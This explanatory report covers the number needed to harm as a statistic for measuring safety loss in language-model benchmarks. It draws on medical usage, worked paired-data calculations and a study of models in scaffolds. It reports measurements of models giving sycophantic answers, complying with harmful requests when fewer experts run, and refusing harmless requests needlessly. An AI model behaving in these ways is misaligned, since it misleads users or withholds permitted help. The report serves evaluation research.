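# Number needed to harm as a measure of safety loss in language model evaluations

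## What is the number needed to harm, and where does it come from?

The number needed to harm (NNH) measures how much more often something bad happens after a change. In medicine, the change is usually a drug, and the NNH is the number of patients who would have to take it, on average, for one more of them to be harmed than if none had taken it. In tests of language models, the change is to the conditions under which a model works, and the NNH is the number of test questions it takes, on average, to get one more unsafe answer than without the change. A lower NNH means a greater loss of safety. A change with an NNH of 5 produces a hundred times as many extra unsafe answers per question as a change with an NNH of 500.

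Doctors have used the number needed to harm, or its counterpart for benefits, the number needed to treat, since 1988. Its first large use on language models was in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which compared six models working alone and inside scaffolds. A scaffold is software around a model that splits tasks, adds steps or calls, and combines the outputs.

### From answers to a safe rate

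A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for sorting the answers into safe and unsafe. The rule depends on the benchmark's subject, so "safe" means something different in each of the four that Gringras used. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about social bias. The safe choice is "unknown" when the text does not contain enough information to settle the question, and the correct answer when it does. TruthfulQA has factual questions, and the safe choice is the true one. In the sycophancy items, a user puts social pressure on the model, for instance by voicing a strong opinion, and the safe answer does not give way to it. For these three benchmarks, a program picks out the option the model chose and checks it against a key. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench. It has 125 requests that a model should refuse and 375 that it should answer, and a second language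 model judges each reply.

A needless refusal, a biased guess and a false statement therefore all count as unsafe, with equal weight in the scoring. One "extra unsafe answer" can be any of them.

Whatever the rule, each answer is scored 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe). The safe rate is the average of these scores, so a model that gives 450 safe answers to 500 benchmark items has a safe rate of 90%. Some papers count the failures instead. *SGM* (2025), which presents a way to make models that handle both images and text less toxic, reports a harmful rate, which is one minus the safe rate, or 10% in the example above.

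### The drop, the relative risk and the confidence interval

An NNH compares a baseline condition, such as the bare model, with a changed condition, such as the same model inside a scaffold. The drop, D, is the safe rate in the baseline condition minus the safe rate in the changed condition. If a model's safe rate is 90% on its own and 85% in a scaffold, D is 5 percentage points (pp), the unit for a difference between two percentages. Calling this "5% lower" would be ambiguous, because it could also mean lower by 5% of 90, which is 4.5 points.

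In this report, a positive drop means the change made the model less safe. Some papers subtract in the opposite order. Gringras takes the changed rate minus the baseline rate, so a loss of 7.3 pp appears there as −7.3.

The same two rates also give the relative risk, which *The number needed to treat* (Cook and Sackett, 1995) defines as the probability of an event in the treated group divided by its probability in the control group. In the example, unsafe answers go from 10% to 15%, so the relative risk of an unsafe answer is 1.5, an increase of half. For safe answers, the same change in the model gives a relative risk of 85/90, or 0.94, which sounds small.

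The drop does not have this ambiguity. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter in Cochrane's handbook for systematic reviews of medical evidence, points out that swapping the event for its opposite only reverses the sign of a risk difference but can substantially change a risk ratio. This is convenient for benchmarks because some papers report safe rates and others report harmful rates, and a fall of 5 pp in one is a rise of 5 pp in the other.

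Both measures are estimates, because a benchmark has a limited number of items and another set of the same kind would give somewhat different rates. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. Intervals in this report are at the 95% level unless stated otherwise. For the loss of 7.3 percentage points, Gringras gives an interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

### One divided by the drop

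With D written as a proportion, and D greater than zero, the definition is

NNH = 1/D.

For the model that goes from 90% safe to 85%, D is 0.05 and the NNH is 1/0.05 = 20, or 100/5 in percentage points. Over 1,000 items, the model would give about 100 unsafe answers on its own and about 150 in the scaffold. That is 50 more, or one extra unsafe answer for every 20 items.

The 20 is easy to overinterpret. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, object to stating such numbers in medicine as concretely as "50 patients need to be treated to prevent one adverse outcome". They offer a longer wording that presents the result as an average, for patients like those in the study, relative to a comparison group. In the example, this would mean that if 20 items like those on the benchmark went through the scaffold, on average one more answer would be unsafe than if the same 20 items had gone to the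 model on its own.

An NNH of 20 therefore means one extra unsafe answer per 20 on average, not one unsafe answer in total. In the scaffold, about three answers in 20 are unsafe, and two of those three would have been expected anyway. The extra failures are not evenly spaced, so one batch of 20 may contain none and the next several.

An NNH of 20 also doesn't show how safe the model was to begin with. A model that falls from 60% safe to 55% has an NNH of 20 as well. Higgins and colleagues make the same point about risk differences in medicine. A rise of two percentage points may be insignificant if the risk goes from 58% to 60%, but potentially important if it goes from 1% to 3%. Both rises give an NNH of 50, though the risk triples in the second case and grows by only a small fraction in the first. An NNH should therefore be reported with its baseline rate.

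If the changed condition is safer, D is negative, and one divided by its absolute value is called the number needed to benefit. A model whose share of safe answers rises from 85% to 90% has a D of −0.05 and a number needed to benefit of 20, meaning one fewer unsafe answer per 20 items on average. Gringras defines the NNH as one divided by the absolute value of the difference, so a reader has to check the sign of the difference to see whether safety rose or fell. If D is zero, the NNH has no finite value, and Altman (1998), in *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat*, treats it as infinite.

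The confidence interval converts the same way as the estimate, by taking the reciprocal of each end. The ends swap because a larger difference gives a smaller number. In Altman's example, a difference of 10 percentage points with an interval of 5 to 15 percentage points becomes a number of 10 with an interval of 6.7 to 20.

### Where medicine got it

The number needed to harm grew out of a measure of benefit, the number needed to treat, which Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts (1988) introduced in *An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The paper opens with a physician who has a few spare minutes with a patient and could use them to check blood pressure, give advice about dietary fat, ask about possible warning signs of a stroke or show the patient how to use nicotine chewing gum. To choose, the physician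 needs to know how much each would achieve for the effort. The number needed to treat expresses this as the number of patients a physician must treat to expect to prevent one bad event.

A relative risk is a poor guide to whether to treat a patient. Cook and Sackett show why with pooled trials of drugs for high blood pressure. Among patients with moderately raised pressure, about 20% of those on placebo had a stroke within five years, compared with 12% of those on the drugs. For patients with mildly raised pressure, the figures were 1.5% and 0.9%. The relative reduction in risk was 40% in both groups, but the absolute reduction was 8 percentage points in the first and 0.6 in the second. A doctor would therefore have to treat about 13 patients with moderately raised pressure for five years to prevent one stroke, compared with about 167 patients with mildly raised pressure.

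The same property of ratios can cause a scare when the outcome is a harm. In 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis, a blood clot in a vessel, and many women stopped taking the pill. In the studies behind the warning, about 1 in 7,000 women on second-generation pills had a thrombosis, compared with about 2 in 7,000 on third-generation pills. The relative risk was 2, but the absolute risk rose by about 1 in 7,000, or 0.014 pp, so the number needed to harm was about 7,000.

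The table includes these cases, the benchmark example, and Root and Smeeth's comparison for statins. Statins are drugs that lower the risk of heart attacks and strokes by about a fifth, whatever the patient's starting risk. All the rates are for the bad event, so the benchmark row shows the rate of unsafe answers.

| Case | Baseline risk | Changed risk | Relative risk | Difference | Number needed |
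|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate high blood pressure, 5 years | 20% | 12% | 0.6 | 8 pp | 13 to benefit |
| Mild high blood pressure, 5 years | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.6 | 0.6 pp | 167 to benefit |
| Statins, high-risk patient, 10 years | 20% | 16% | 0.8 | 4 pp | 25 to benefit |
| Statins, low-risk patient, 10 years | 1% | 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.2 pp | 500 to benefit |
| Newer contraceptive pill | 1 in 7,000 | 2 in 7,000 | 2 | 0.014 pp | 7,000 to harm |
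| Benchmark example | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 5 pp | 20 to harm |

A number needed to treat applies to patients at a particular level of risk, so doctors have to adjust it for anyone else. Cook and Sackett found during ward rounds that the adjustment took time and sometimes went wrong, and they proposed a shortcut. For a patient at half the risk of those in the trial, the doctor divides the trial's number by one half, so 12.5 becomes 25. The shortcut works only if the treatment cuts risk by the same fraction at both levels of risk.

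Doctors at first used the term "number needed to harm" for a negative number needed to treat, which is what the reciprocal gives when a treatment makes things worse. Altman explains that a number needed to treat of −20 means one fewer patient would have a good outcome for every 20 who get the new treatment instead of the standard one. He thought the usual abbreviations, NNT and NNH, were poor and suggested NNTB and NNTH, for the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more to benefit or to be harmed. Both sets of abbreviations are still in use. *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH in early breast cancer*, an analysis of cancer trials, uses NNT and NNH in its title and explains NNTB and NNTH in its text.

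Medical studies now commonly report a number needed to harm. *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature* (Mendes, Alves and Batel-Marques, 2017) collected 51 drug studies from leading general medical journals that reported numbers needed to treat or harm. Of these, 25 gave one for a harm, and 14 of those 25 also gave one for a benefit. In medicine the two numbers often describe different outcomes of the same drug, such as the strokes it prevents and the bleeding it causes, and a doctor weighs one against the other. The benchmark version is closer to Altman's negative number, because it covers a single outcome, the safe answer, which has become less common. Any gain in usefulness from a scaffold has to be measured separately.

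### What carries over to a benchmark

Cook and Sackett assume a trial in which each patient is randomly assigned to a treatment or a placebo, doctors follow everyone for a fixed time, and each patient either has the event or does not. The two conditions and the yes-or-no outcome apply to a benchmark without adjustment. The baseline risk also has an exact counterpart, which is the share of unsafe answers under the baseline condition.

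Applying the number needed to harm to language models requires substitutes for the patient, the treatment and the follow-up period. The test item replaces the patient or, when several models answer the same items, one model's answer to one item does. Gringras tested six models on 2,617 items under four conditions, collecting 62,808 answers. The substitution is loose because patients in a trial at least come from among the people who have the illness, whereas benchmark developers write or select items, often because they are difficult. The changed condition replaces the treatment, and may be a scaffold, a new wording of the instructions or a different question format.

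Benchmarks have no real equivalent of a trial's follow-up period. A stroke can happen at any time in a five-year trial, and a longer trial would usually record more strokes and arrive at a smaller number needed to treat. This is why Mendes and colleagues include the time frame among the things that determine the number, along with the comparison, the baseline risk and the outcome. A benchmark item gets one scored answer, so the benchmark NNH is a number per answer, with no "per year" attached. A scaffold may call the model several times to produce that answer, so the NNH is not a number per model call.

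In an ordinary trial, each patient gets either the drug or the placebo, so nobody learns how that patient would have fared on the other. A benchmark has the advantage that each item can be tested under both conditions, much as patients in a crossover trial take both treatments in turn and serve as their own controls. The calculation can therefore start from pairs of answers to the same item.

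## How is it calculated from paired safety results?

When a model answers the same n items under both conditions, each item has a pair of scores, and there are four possible pairs. A two-by-two table counts them:

| | Safe in changed condition | Unsafe in changed condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe in baseline condition** | a | b |
| **Unsafe in baseline condition** | c | d |

The items counted in b and c are flips: b went from safe to unsafe, and c went from unsafe to safe. The baseline safe rate is (a + b)/n and the changed safe rate is (a + c)/n. Subtracting one from the other removes a, which leaves

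D = (b − c)/n

and, when b is larger than c,

NNH = 1/D = n/(b − c).

Items whose scores stay the same affect the result only through n. If an evaluator doubles the length of a benchmark by adding easy items that the model answers safely in both conditions, the number of flips stays the same while n doubles. The NNH therefore doubles, even though the results on the original items haven't changed. The formula also uses only the difference between b and c, so flips in opposite directions offset each other.

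### A worked example

Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) report the counts needed for this calculation in *SafeStart*. They study mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks ("experts") and send each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. Operators can speed up such a model by running fewer experts per token, and they usually check only whether it stays accurate. The researchers tested whether the faster model still refuses harmful requests.

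The test set has 472 harmful requests from two benchmarks, 159 from HarmBench and 313 from StrongREJECT. Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies content, labels each response safe or harmful. The figures below are for Qwen3-30B, given the requests without any added text that discourages refusal. The model normally runs 8 experts per token, and in this baseline condition it gave 6 harmful responses. In the changed conditions, it runs 6, 4 or 2 experts. The paper gives b, c and the rates, and a and d are calculated from them.

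| Active experts | a | b | c | d | D | NNH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 465 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | not finite |
| 4 | 458 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1.27 pp | 79 |
| 2 | 319 | 147 | 4 | 2 | 30.30 pp | 3.3 |

With 4 experts, D is (8 − 2)/472, or 0.0127, and the NNH is 472/6, or about 79. With 2 experts, the NNH is 472/143, or about 3.3. With 6 experts, the two flips offset each other, so the NNH has no finite value. Those two flips may be noise. When the researchers reran the unmodified model with the prompts in a different order, they also got one flip each way, because computation on the graphics processor is not exactly reproducible.

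The NNH of 79 depends on a net difference of six answers out of 472. A single wrong label from Llama Guard 3 could change that difference to seven or five, which would make the NNH about 67 (472/7) or 94 (472/5). With 2 experts, the same error would leave the NNH at 3.3.

The NNH of 3.3 has a different problem. With 2 experts, the model barely works, and its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems falls from 92.7% to 3.1%. Of the 147 responses that flipped to harmful, 67 are degenerate text, meaning that more than half of their three-word sequences are repeats. Under a second automated judge, the HarmBench classifier, harmful responses rose by only 1.48 pp, which would make the NNH about 67. The arithmetic is the same for both judges, so the reliability of the NNH depends on the labels used to count b and c.

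### The standard error

The standard error of D estimates how much D would typically vary from one set of n items to another of the same kind. To find it, give each item +1 if it flips to unsafe, −1 if it flips to safe and 0 if its score stays the same. D is the average of these numbers. Their squares are 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, so the average square is (b + c)/n, and the variance is that average minus D². Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives

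SE = √[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n.

With 4 experts, the standard error is √(10 − 36/472)/472, or 0.67 pp. The 95% confidence interval is D ± 1.96 standard errors, or −0.04 to 2.58 pp. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues get nearly the same interval, 0.00 to 2.54 pp, with a bootstrap. They drew 472 prompts at random from the original 472, with repeats allowed, and recalculated D. They did this 10,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. Both intervals reach zero, which makes them hard to convert into intervals for the NNH.

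A trial that gives each treatment to different patients needs another formula. Bailey-Classen, Parikh and colleagues (2022), in *Concept of the Number Needed to Treat*, set out the standard one in a review of spinal cord stimulation for pain. For two groups of n with safe rates p₁ and p₂, it is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

They give only this formula, although two of the ten studies in their review were crossover trials, where a paired formula would suit the data better.

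Applied to the three settings of Qwen3-30B, the two formulas give:

| Active experts | Paired standard error | Unpaired standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30 pp | 0.73 pp |
| 4 | 0.67 pp | 0.89 pp |
| 2 | 2.20 pp | 2.20 pp |

With 4 experts, the unpaired formula widens the interval to −0.47 to 3.01 pp. Testing the two versions of the model on different prompts would require about 1.8 times as many prompts per version to match the precision of the paired comparison.

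Pairing tends to narrow the interval because a model that handles a request safely in one condition usually does so in the other. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. The unpaired formula sets the covariance to zero. In the two-by-two table the covariance is (ad − bc)/n², so pairing narrows the interval whenever ad is larger than bc.

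Pairing usually reduces the standard error, but this gain can disappear. With 4 experts, the damaged model responded harmfully to 4 of the 6 requests that had drawn a harmful response from the full model, and to 8 of the other 466. With 2 experts, it responded harmfully to 2 of the 6 (33%) and 147 of the 466 (32%). The full model's response to a request then gave almost no information about the damaged model's response, so pairing barely changed the standard error.

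### Testing the flips

Using 1.96 in the interval assumes that D follows a normal distribution, which is doubtful with only ten flips. The exact McNemar test avoids this assumption by using only the flips. If the change has no overall effect on safety, a flip is equally likely to go either way. The test calculates the probability that the flips would then split at least as unevenly as they did.

For 8 flips one way and 2 the other, the p-value can be calculated from ten tosses of a fair coin. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 56 contain eight or more heads and another 56 contain eight or more tails, so the p-value is 112/1,024, or 0.109, as in the paper. It is about 10⁻³⁸ for the 147 and 4 flips with 2 experts, and 1 for one flip each way.

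A p-value of 0.109 is weak evidence that running 4 experts makes Qwen3-30B less safe. Ten flips are too few to settle the question, so the result doesn't show that the change is harmless either. If there had been one flip back to safe instead of two, the p-value would have been 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test does not depend on the total number of prompts. Ten flips that split 8 to 2 among 47,200 prompts would also have a p-value of 0.109, but the NNH would be about 7,900 instead of 79. An evaluator therefore needs the p-value to assess the direction of the change and the NNH to assess its size.

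### Several models answering the same items

The formulas so far treat each pair of answers as independent of the others, which is reasonable when one model answers separate items. It isn't when several models answer the same items, because when one model fails an item in a scaffold, the others may fail it too. Gringras used six models and 2,617 items, which make 15,702 pairs for each scaffold, but these carry less information than 15,702 independent pairs would. In the extreme case where all six models always flipped together, the true standard error would be √6, or about 2.4, times the one from the paired formula.

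The McNemar test has the same weakness. Gringras used an approximate version of it on 945 pairs of answers to sycophancy items, comparing a baseline with map-reduce, a scaffold that splits a task into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the results. In these pairs, the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. Under map-reduce, 154 answers flipped towards agreeing with the user and 95 flipped away from it, which gives a p-value of 0.00024. Gringras warns that the test ignores that five models saw the same items, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

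Resampling by item solves this problem. Gringras drew 2,617 items at random with repeats allowed, kept every model's answers to each item under both conditions, and recalculated D. Gringras repeated this 2,000 times, and the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting values. Because all the answers to an item stay together, the interval reflects the correlation between conditions, which narrows it, and the correlation between models, which widens it.

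The table compares these intervals with unpaired ones. It includes two other scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason and call simple tools in a loop, and a multi-agent scaffold uses a second copy of the model to criticise the first answer.

| Scaffold | Drop | Unpaired interval | Interval from resampling items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.8 pp | −0.2 to 1.7 pp | 0.2 to 1.2 pp |
| Multi-agent | 0.8 pp | −0.1 to 1.8 pp | 0.2 to 1.5 pp |
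| Map-reduce | 7.3 pp | 6.3 to 8.3 pp | 6.4 to 8.1 pp |

The resampled intervals are narrower in all three rows, so pairing narrowed them more than sharing items among models widened them. For ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold, the interval includes zero under one method but not the other. However, resampling items captures only the uncertainty from the choice of items. It treats the six models as fixed, so these intervals do not account for how a seventh model might differ.

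*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urged people who test language models to adopt methods of this kind, which were already standard in other fields. It recommended analysing paired differences when two models answer the same questions, and clustering standard errors when questions come in related groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warned that intervals based on the normal distribution tend to be too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The worked example's 472 prompts are probably enough by that standard, but only ten of them flipped with 4 experts.

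### Missing answers

The formula (b − c)/n needs two scores for every item, but real data have missing answers. Gringras excluded 2,696 of the 62,808 answers, including 625 that were empty. An evaluator can use all records, calculating each condition's safe rate from whatever answers that condition has, or use only complete pairs, dropping any item that lacks one of its two answers. Both methods give the same result if nothing is missing.

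Gringras uses all records for the main results and complete pairs for a set of tests on each benchmark. For map-reduce on TruthfulQA, the drop is about 19.3 pp either way. On the combined XSTest and OR-Bench items, map-reduce raised the safe rate by 8.4 pp over all records but 6.7 pp over complete pairs, so the number needed to benefit is 12 with all records and 15 with complete pairs. The unpaired answers must have lowered the bare model's safe rate or raised the scaffold's.

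Using only complete pairs compares both conditions on the same items, but it can make a scaffold look safer than it is if the scaffold tends to produce no result on the hardest items, since those items are excluded. Medical researchers face the same choice when patients leave a trial. Bailey-Classen and colleagues calculated each number needed to treat twice, once for everyone assigned to a treatment and once for those with data at follow-up, and the results differed.

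A third option is to count a failed answer as unsafe. Gringras does this for multiple-choice answers that the scoring program cannot read, and also reports results without them. For Gemini 3 Pro in the ReAct scaffold, counting these answers as unsafe gives a 1.6 pp drop in safety and an NNH of about 60, while leaving them out gives a 0.6 pp gain and a number needed to benefit of about 170. Whether an unreadable answer is a safety failure depends on what the system would do with it, so an evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results.

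### Keeping the direction

Because Gringras uses 1/|D|, a gain in safety can have the same NNH as a loss. Map-reduce has an NNH of 12 on BBQ, where it lowers the safe rate. On XSTest and OR-Bench it raises the safe rate by 8.4 pp, and the formula also gives 12. The paper reports NNH only for benchmarks where safety fell, but it proposes a scorecard with an NNH beside every benchmark score.

Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safe rate by 16.8 pp and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 pp. Taking absolute values gives an NNH of 6 for Opus and 5 for Llama 4. A reader who knows that a lower NNH means more harm would conclude that map-reduce reduced Llama 4's safety more than Opus's, even though Llama 4 became safer on these items.

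Bailey-Classen and colleagues avoid this by keeping the minus sign, which the paired formula produces without any extra step. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cut another model, Moonlight-16B, from 6 active experts to 4, 15 responses to the plain requests became harmful and 38 stopped being harmful. The formula gives 472/(15 − 38), or about −21, a number needed to benefit of 21.

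## What has it been used to show about language models?

The main use of the NNH on language models is Gringras's comparison of scaffolds. Developers usually run safety benchmarks on the bare model, but many products put a scaffold between the user and the model. Gringras tested whether a safe rate measured on the bare model holds inside a scaffold. The study first appeared in March 2026, and the results below come from an October revision.

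Gringras is a medical doctor and law graduate, not a machine learning researcher, and took much of the design from clinical trials. In a post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras explains that the idea came from a joint exercise in late 2024 by the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes. All three ran the same mathematics test on the same model but got different results, because of small differences in how they extracted the model's answers and how long they let those answers be. Gringras thought doctors would have treated a similar disagreement over one blood sample as a crisis.

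### Three scaffolds and a direct call

The six models were Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, in the versions available in February 2026. Gringras tested every model on every benchmark item under four conditions. The baseline was a direct call, in which the model received the benchmark's instructions and the item, and answered once. In the other three, the model worked inside a scaffold.

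ReAct loops through reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds. The tools are a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search that covers only the prompt, so the model cannot look up outside information. The scaffold calls the model again only if the model has used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with records of whether it did. In the other three-quarters, ReAct was a single call with extra instructions, so a large effect would have been surprising.

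The multi-agent scaffold is the only one of the three with a built-in safety check. A second copy of the model, with its own prompt, checks the first copy's answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first copy may then revise its answer once.

Map-reduce changes the task the most. One call splits an item, usually into three sub-questions, and each sub-question is then answered in a separate call that contains nothing else from the item. A final call combines the partial answers and includes the original question and its answer options again, so one item takes about five calls. For a BBQ item, the sub-questions might include what the passage reveals about the people in it and who did the thing in question. Gringras chose map-reduce because businesses often use it to break up large tasks.

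Gringras wrote the prompts inside each scaffold and describes the scaffolds as reasonable defaults, not versions tuned for a real product. The study therefore measures the effect of these particular scaffolds and their prompts, and a different map-reduce scaffold could do better or worse.

### What Gringras fixed in advance

Before collecting data, Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses, the statistical model and the scoring rules. This practice, called pre-registration, makes it harder for researchers to choose an analysis after seeing which one gives the most striking result. The plan also set an equivalence margin of 2 pp either way. The hypotheses included a prediction for each benchmark:

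| Benchmark | Items | What it tests | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | Avoiding social bias | Scaffolds produce more "unknown" answers |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Avoiding common falsehoods | No change |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | The multi-agent scaffold refuses more harmless requests |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Resisting pressure to agree with the user | The multi-agent scaffold makes models less sycophantic |

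Only the prediction about sycophancy was correct. Gringras also expected safety to fall steadily as scaffolds became more complex, but it stayed almost level until the map-reduce scaffold, where it dropped. The failed predictions are a good sign that Gringras reported the study honestly, since an author free to rewrite the predictions afterwards would probably have made them fit the results.

The study departed from its registered plan in three ways, all listed in the paper. Gringras added Mistral Large 2 after registering the plan and replaced the planned regression with a simpler one. A configuration error limited every model call to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 in the scaffolds. Of the 625 empty answers that Gringras excluded, 519 had reached the output limit.

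Gringras also borrowed blinding from clinical trials, where the person who assesses a patient often does not know which treatment the patient received. Blinding matters only for the replies to XSTest and OR-Bench, because a program scores the multiple-choice answers and would give the same scores either way. These replies make up 19.3% of the answers. Before Gemini 3 Flash judged them, software removed traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model being tested, and replaced the labels with random codes.

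After exclusions, 60,112 answers remained. Most of the excluded answers were Gemini's 2,000 replies to the sycophancy items, which had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. The pooled results therefore include sycophancy scores for only five of the six models.

To check whether scaffolds simply make models worse at answering questions, Gringras ran another 500 items that test factual knowledge about AI rather than safety. No scaffold significantly lowered the models' accuracy on them.

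### The pooled results

Pooled over all the models and benchmarks, the results were:

| Condition | Safe rate | Drop | NNH | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 0.8 pp | 133 | 0.96 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | 0.8 pp | 119 | 0.95 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 7.3 pp | 14 | 0.64 |

Over 10,000 benchmark items, ReAct would produce about 75 more unsafe answers than direct calls, the multi-agent scaffold about 84 more, and map-reduce about 730 more. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold have the same drop in the table but different NNHs because Gringras calculated the NNHs from the unrounded drops, which are closer to 0.75 and 0.84 pp. Both drops are within the equivalence margin, and the intervals around their NNHs of 133 and 119 are wide.

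The conclusion about map-reduce is much firmer. Gringras repeated the analysis in 18 ways, leaving out some benchmarks or models and changing how unreadable answers were handled. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, with odds ratios between 0.51 and 0.73. The results for the other two scaffolds depended on these choices.

An NNH of 14 averages very different results, including the gain on XSTest and OR-Bench, and some models lost far more than others. Part of the loss comes from how map-reduce handles multiple-choice questions. Gringras treats the benchmark-level results as primary and the pooled rates as a summary index, because "safe" means something different on each benchmark.

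Gringras computed the NNH in the table directly from the raw safe rates. The odds ratios come from a logistic regression, which estimates how each condition changes the odds of a safe answer while holding the language model and the benchmark constant. The p-values also come from the regression, so they do not test the NNH itself.

The odds of a safe answer are the share of safe answers divided by the share of unsafe ones. They are 75.9/24.1, or 3.15, for direct calls and 68.6/31.4, or 2.18, for map-reduce, so the odds ratio is 0.69. The regression gives 0.64 because it compares answers from the same model on the same benchmark, and an odds ratio within such groups is usually further from 1 than the ratio for all the groups combined.

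This makes it risky to convert the published odds ratio into an NNH. Multiplying the baseline odds of 3.15 by the odds ratio of 0.64 gives a safe rate of 66.8%, a drop of 9.1 pp and an NNH of 11, whereas the raw rates give an NNH of 14. The odds ratio is also easy to misread, because the odds of a safe answer fell by 36% while the share of safe answers fell by only about a tenth, from 75.9% to 68.6%.

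### One author, helped by one of the models

Gringras, the study's only author, used Claude Opus 4.6 to help build the scaffolds, scoring software and statistical analysis, and to help prepare the manuscript. The paper calls Opus the "primary implementation partner", and Opus is also one of the six models tested. The paper discloses this in detail, and Gringras writes that confidence in the results should rest on the registered plan, the automated scoring and the repeated analyses, not on the author's ability to reproduce every computation.

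Small decisions in the study's code may have suited Opus better than its competitors. For example, when Opus helped write the prompts or the rules for extracting an answer, it may have favoured formats it handles well. All the models went through the same code, but that does not remove the problem if the code suits one of them. Gringras rates this risk as medium and says the best check would be for someone to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

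As a partial check, leaving Opus out of the results shrinks the map-reduce drop from 7.3 to 5.6 pp, which raises the NNH from 14 to about 18. The ReAct drop shrinks to 0.5 pp, and its NNH rises to about 200. Without Opus, neither ReAct nor the multi-agent scaffold differs significantly from direct calls.

The map-reduce figure moves so much because Opus lost 15.5 pp in that scaffold, more than any other model. This loss does not rule out a bias in Opus's favour, because software that suited Opus only in direct calls would raise its baseline and so exaggerate its loss in a scaffold. The finding that map-reduce lowers measured safety does not depend on Opus, but the exact figure of 14 does.

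### The case for reporting it

Gringras wants every safety benchmark score to come with an NNH, partly because the measure has no arbitrary scale. Someone who builds a safety index from 0 to 100 has to choose how much each component counts, so a fall from 70 to 65 has no meaning outside that index. An NNH is a number of test items, which gives it an advantage over an index. But the drop in percentage points has the same advantage, and the NNH contains no information that the drop lacks.

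Gringras argues for the NNH over the drop because people without statistical training can understand it. He writes that a procurement officer or a regulator can evaluate "one additional failure per N queries" but not a loss of 7.3 percentage points with a very small p-value. That comparison is a little unfair, because "seven more unsafe answers in every hundred" is just as plain and doesn't require taking a reciprocal. The study tested only models, so it provides no evidence about which wording operators understand best. The paper also sometimes describes the NNH of 14 as "every fourteenth query" producing an additional failure, which wrongly suggests that the failures are evenly spaced.

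Gringras also converts NNH into a daily count of additional failures for operators. At 10,000 queries a day, an NNH of 14 means about 714. Gringras's public dashboard shows this with a dot for each of 10,000 queries, but gives about 730 because it divides by 13.7 instead of 14. Both counts assume that real queries behave like the benchmark's items. The dashboard uses results from before the October revision, including an NNH of 165 for the multi-agent scaffold, since revised to 119.

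The strongest argument for reporting an NNH is that it ties a safety score to a way of using the model. Developers publish benchmark scores in a model card, a document describing a new model, and scores on benchmarks like these normally come from direct calls. A company that plans to use map-reduce learns little from a safe rate of 75.9% for direct calls. Calculating an NNH requires testing a second condition, so a rule that required developers to report one would make them run the model in a scaffold too. A rule that required them to report the drop in the safe rate would have the same effect.

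Gringras describes NNH reporting as cheap and recommended it for draft guidance on automated benchmarks from NIST, the US standards agency, which was open for comment until March 31, 2026. The calculation is a simple division, but it requires a second set of answers, which costs money to produce. Gringras separately recommends testing in a scaffold like map-reduce and rates the cost of doing so as medium.

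### The proposed scorecard

Gringras proposes a Scaffold Safety Scorecard for model cards, built around a table of safe rates with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each condition. In the TruthfulQA row, for example, the safe rate would be 83.5% under direct calls, 64.2% under map-reduce, 84.4% under ReAct and 87.6% under the multi-agent scaffold. The scorecard also gives an NNH for each scaffold relative to direct calls. On this row, map-reduce has an NNH of 5, while the multi-agent scaffold has a number needed to benefit of 24.

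The last part is a "methodology stamp", which records whether the evaluators registered their plan, blinded the scoring, checked one judge against another and tried alternative analyses. It doesn't show how well they carried out these precautions or whether they had a conflict of interest. Gringras's own study has such a conflict and would still get a good stamp.

Gringras left out an overall safety score because models rank differently on different benchmarks, so an average would hide what a buyer needs to know. The same objection applies to the study's best-known result, an NNH of 14, which is an average over four benchmarks. To be consistent, the scorecard would have to give an NNH for each cell of the table.

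The plan for adoption has three stages. The first is a demonstration, which the paper provides. The second is use by other researchers, for which Gringras has released the code as an open-source package, ScaffoldSafety. It takes a list of models, scaffolds and benchmarks, runs the tests and produces a scorecard. The third is inclusion in the model cards of AI labs and the reports of safety organisations. This stage depends on the labs, which would have to publish the cases where a scaffold makes their model less safe.

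### A medical benchmark with other measures

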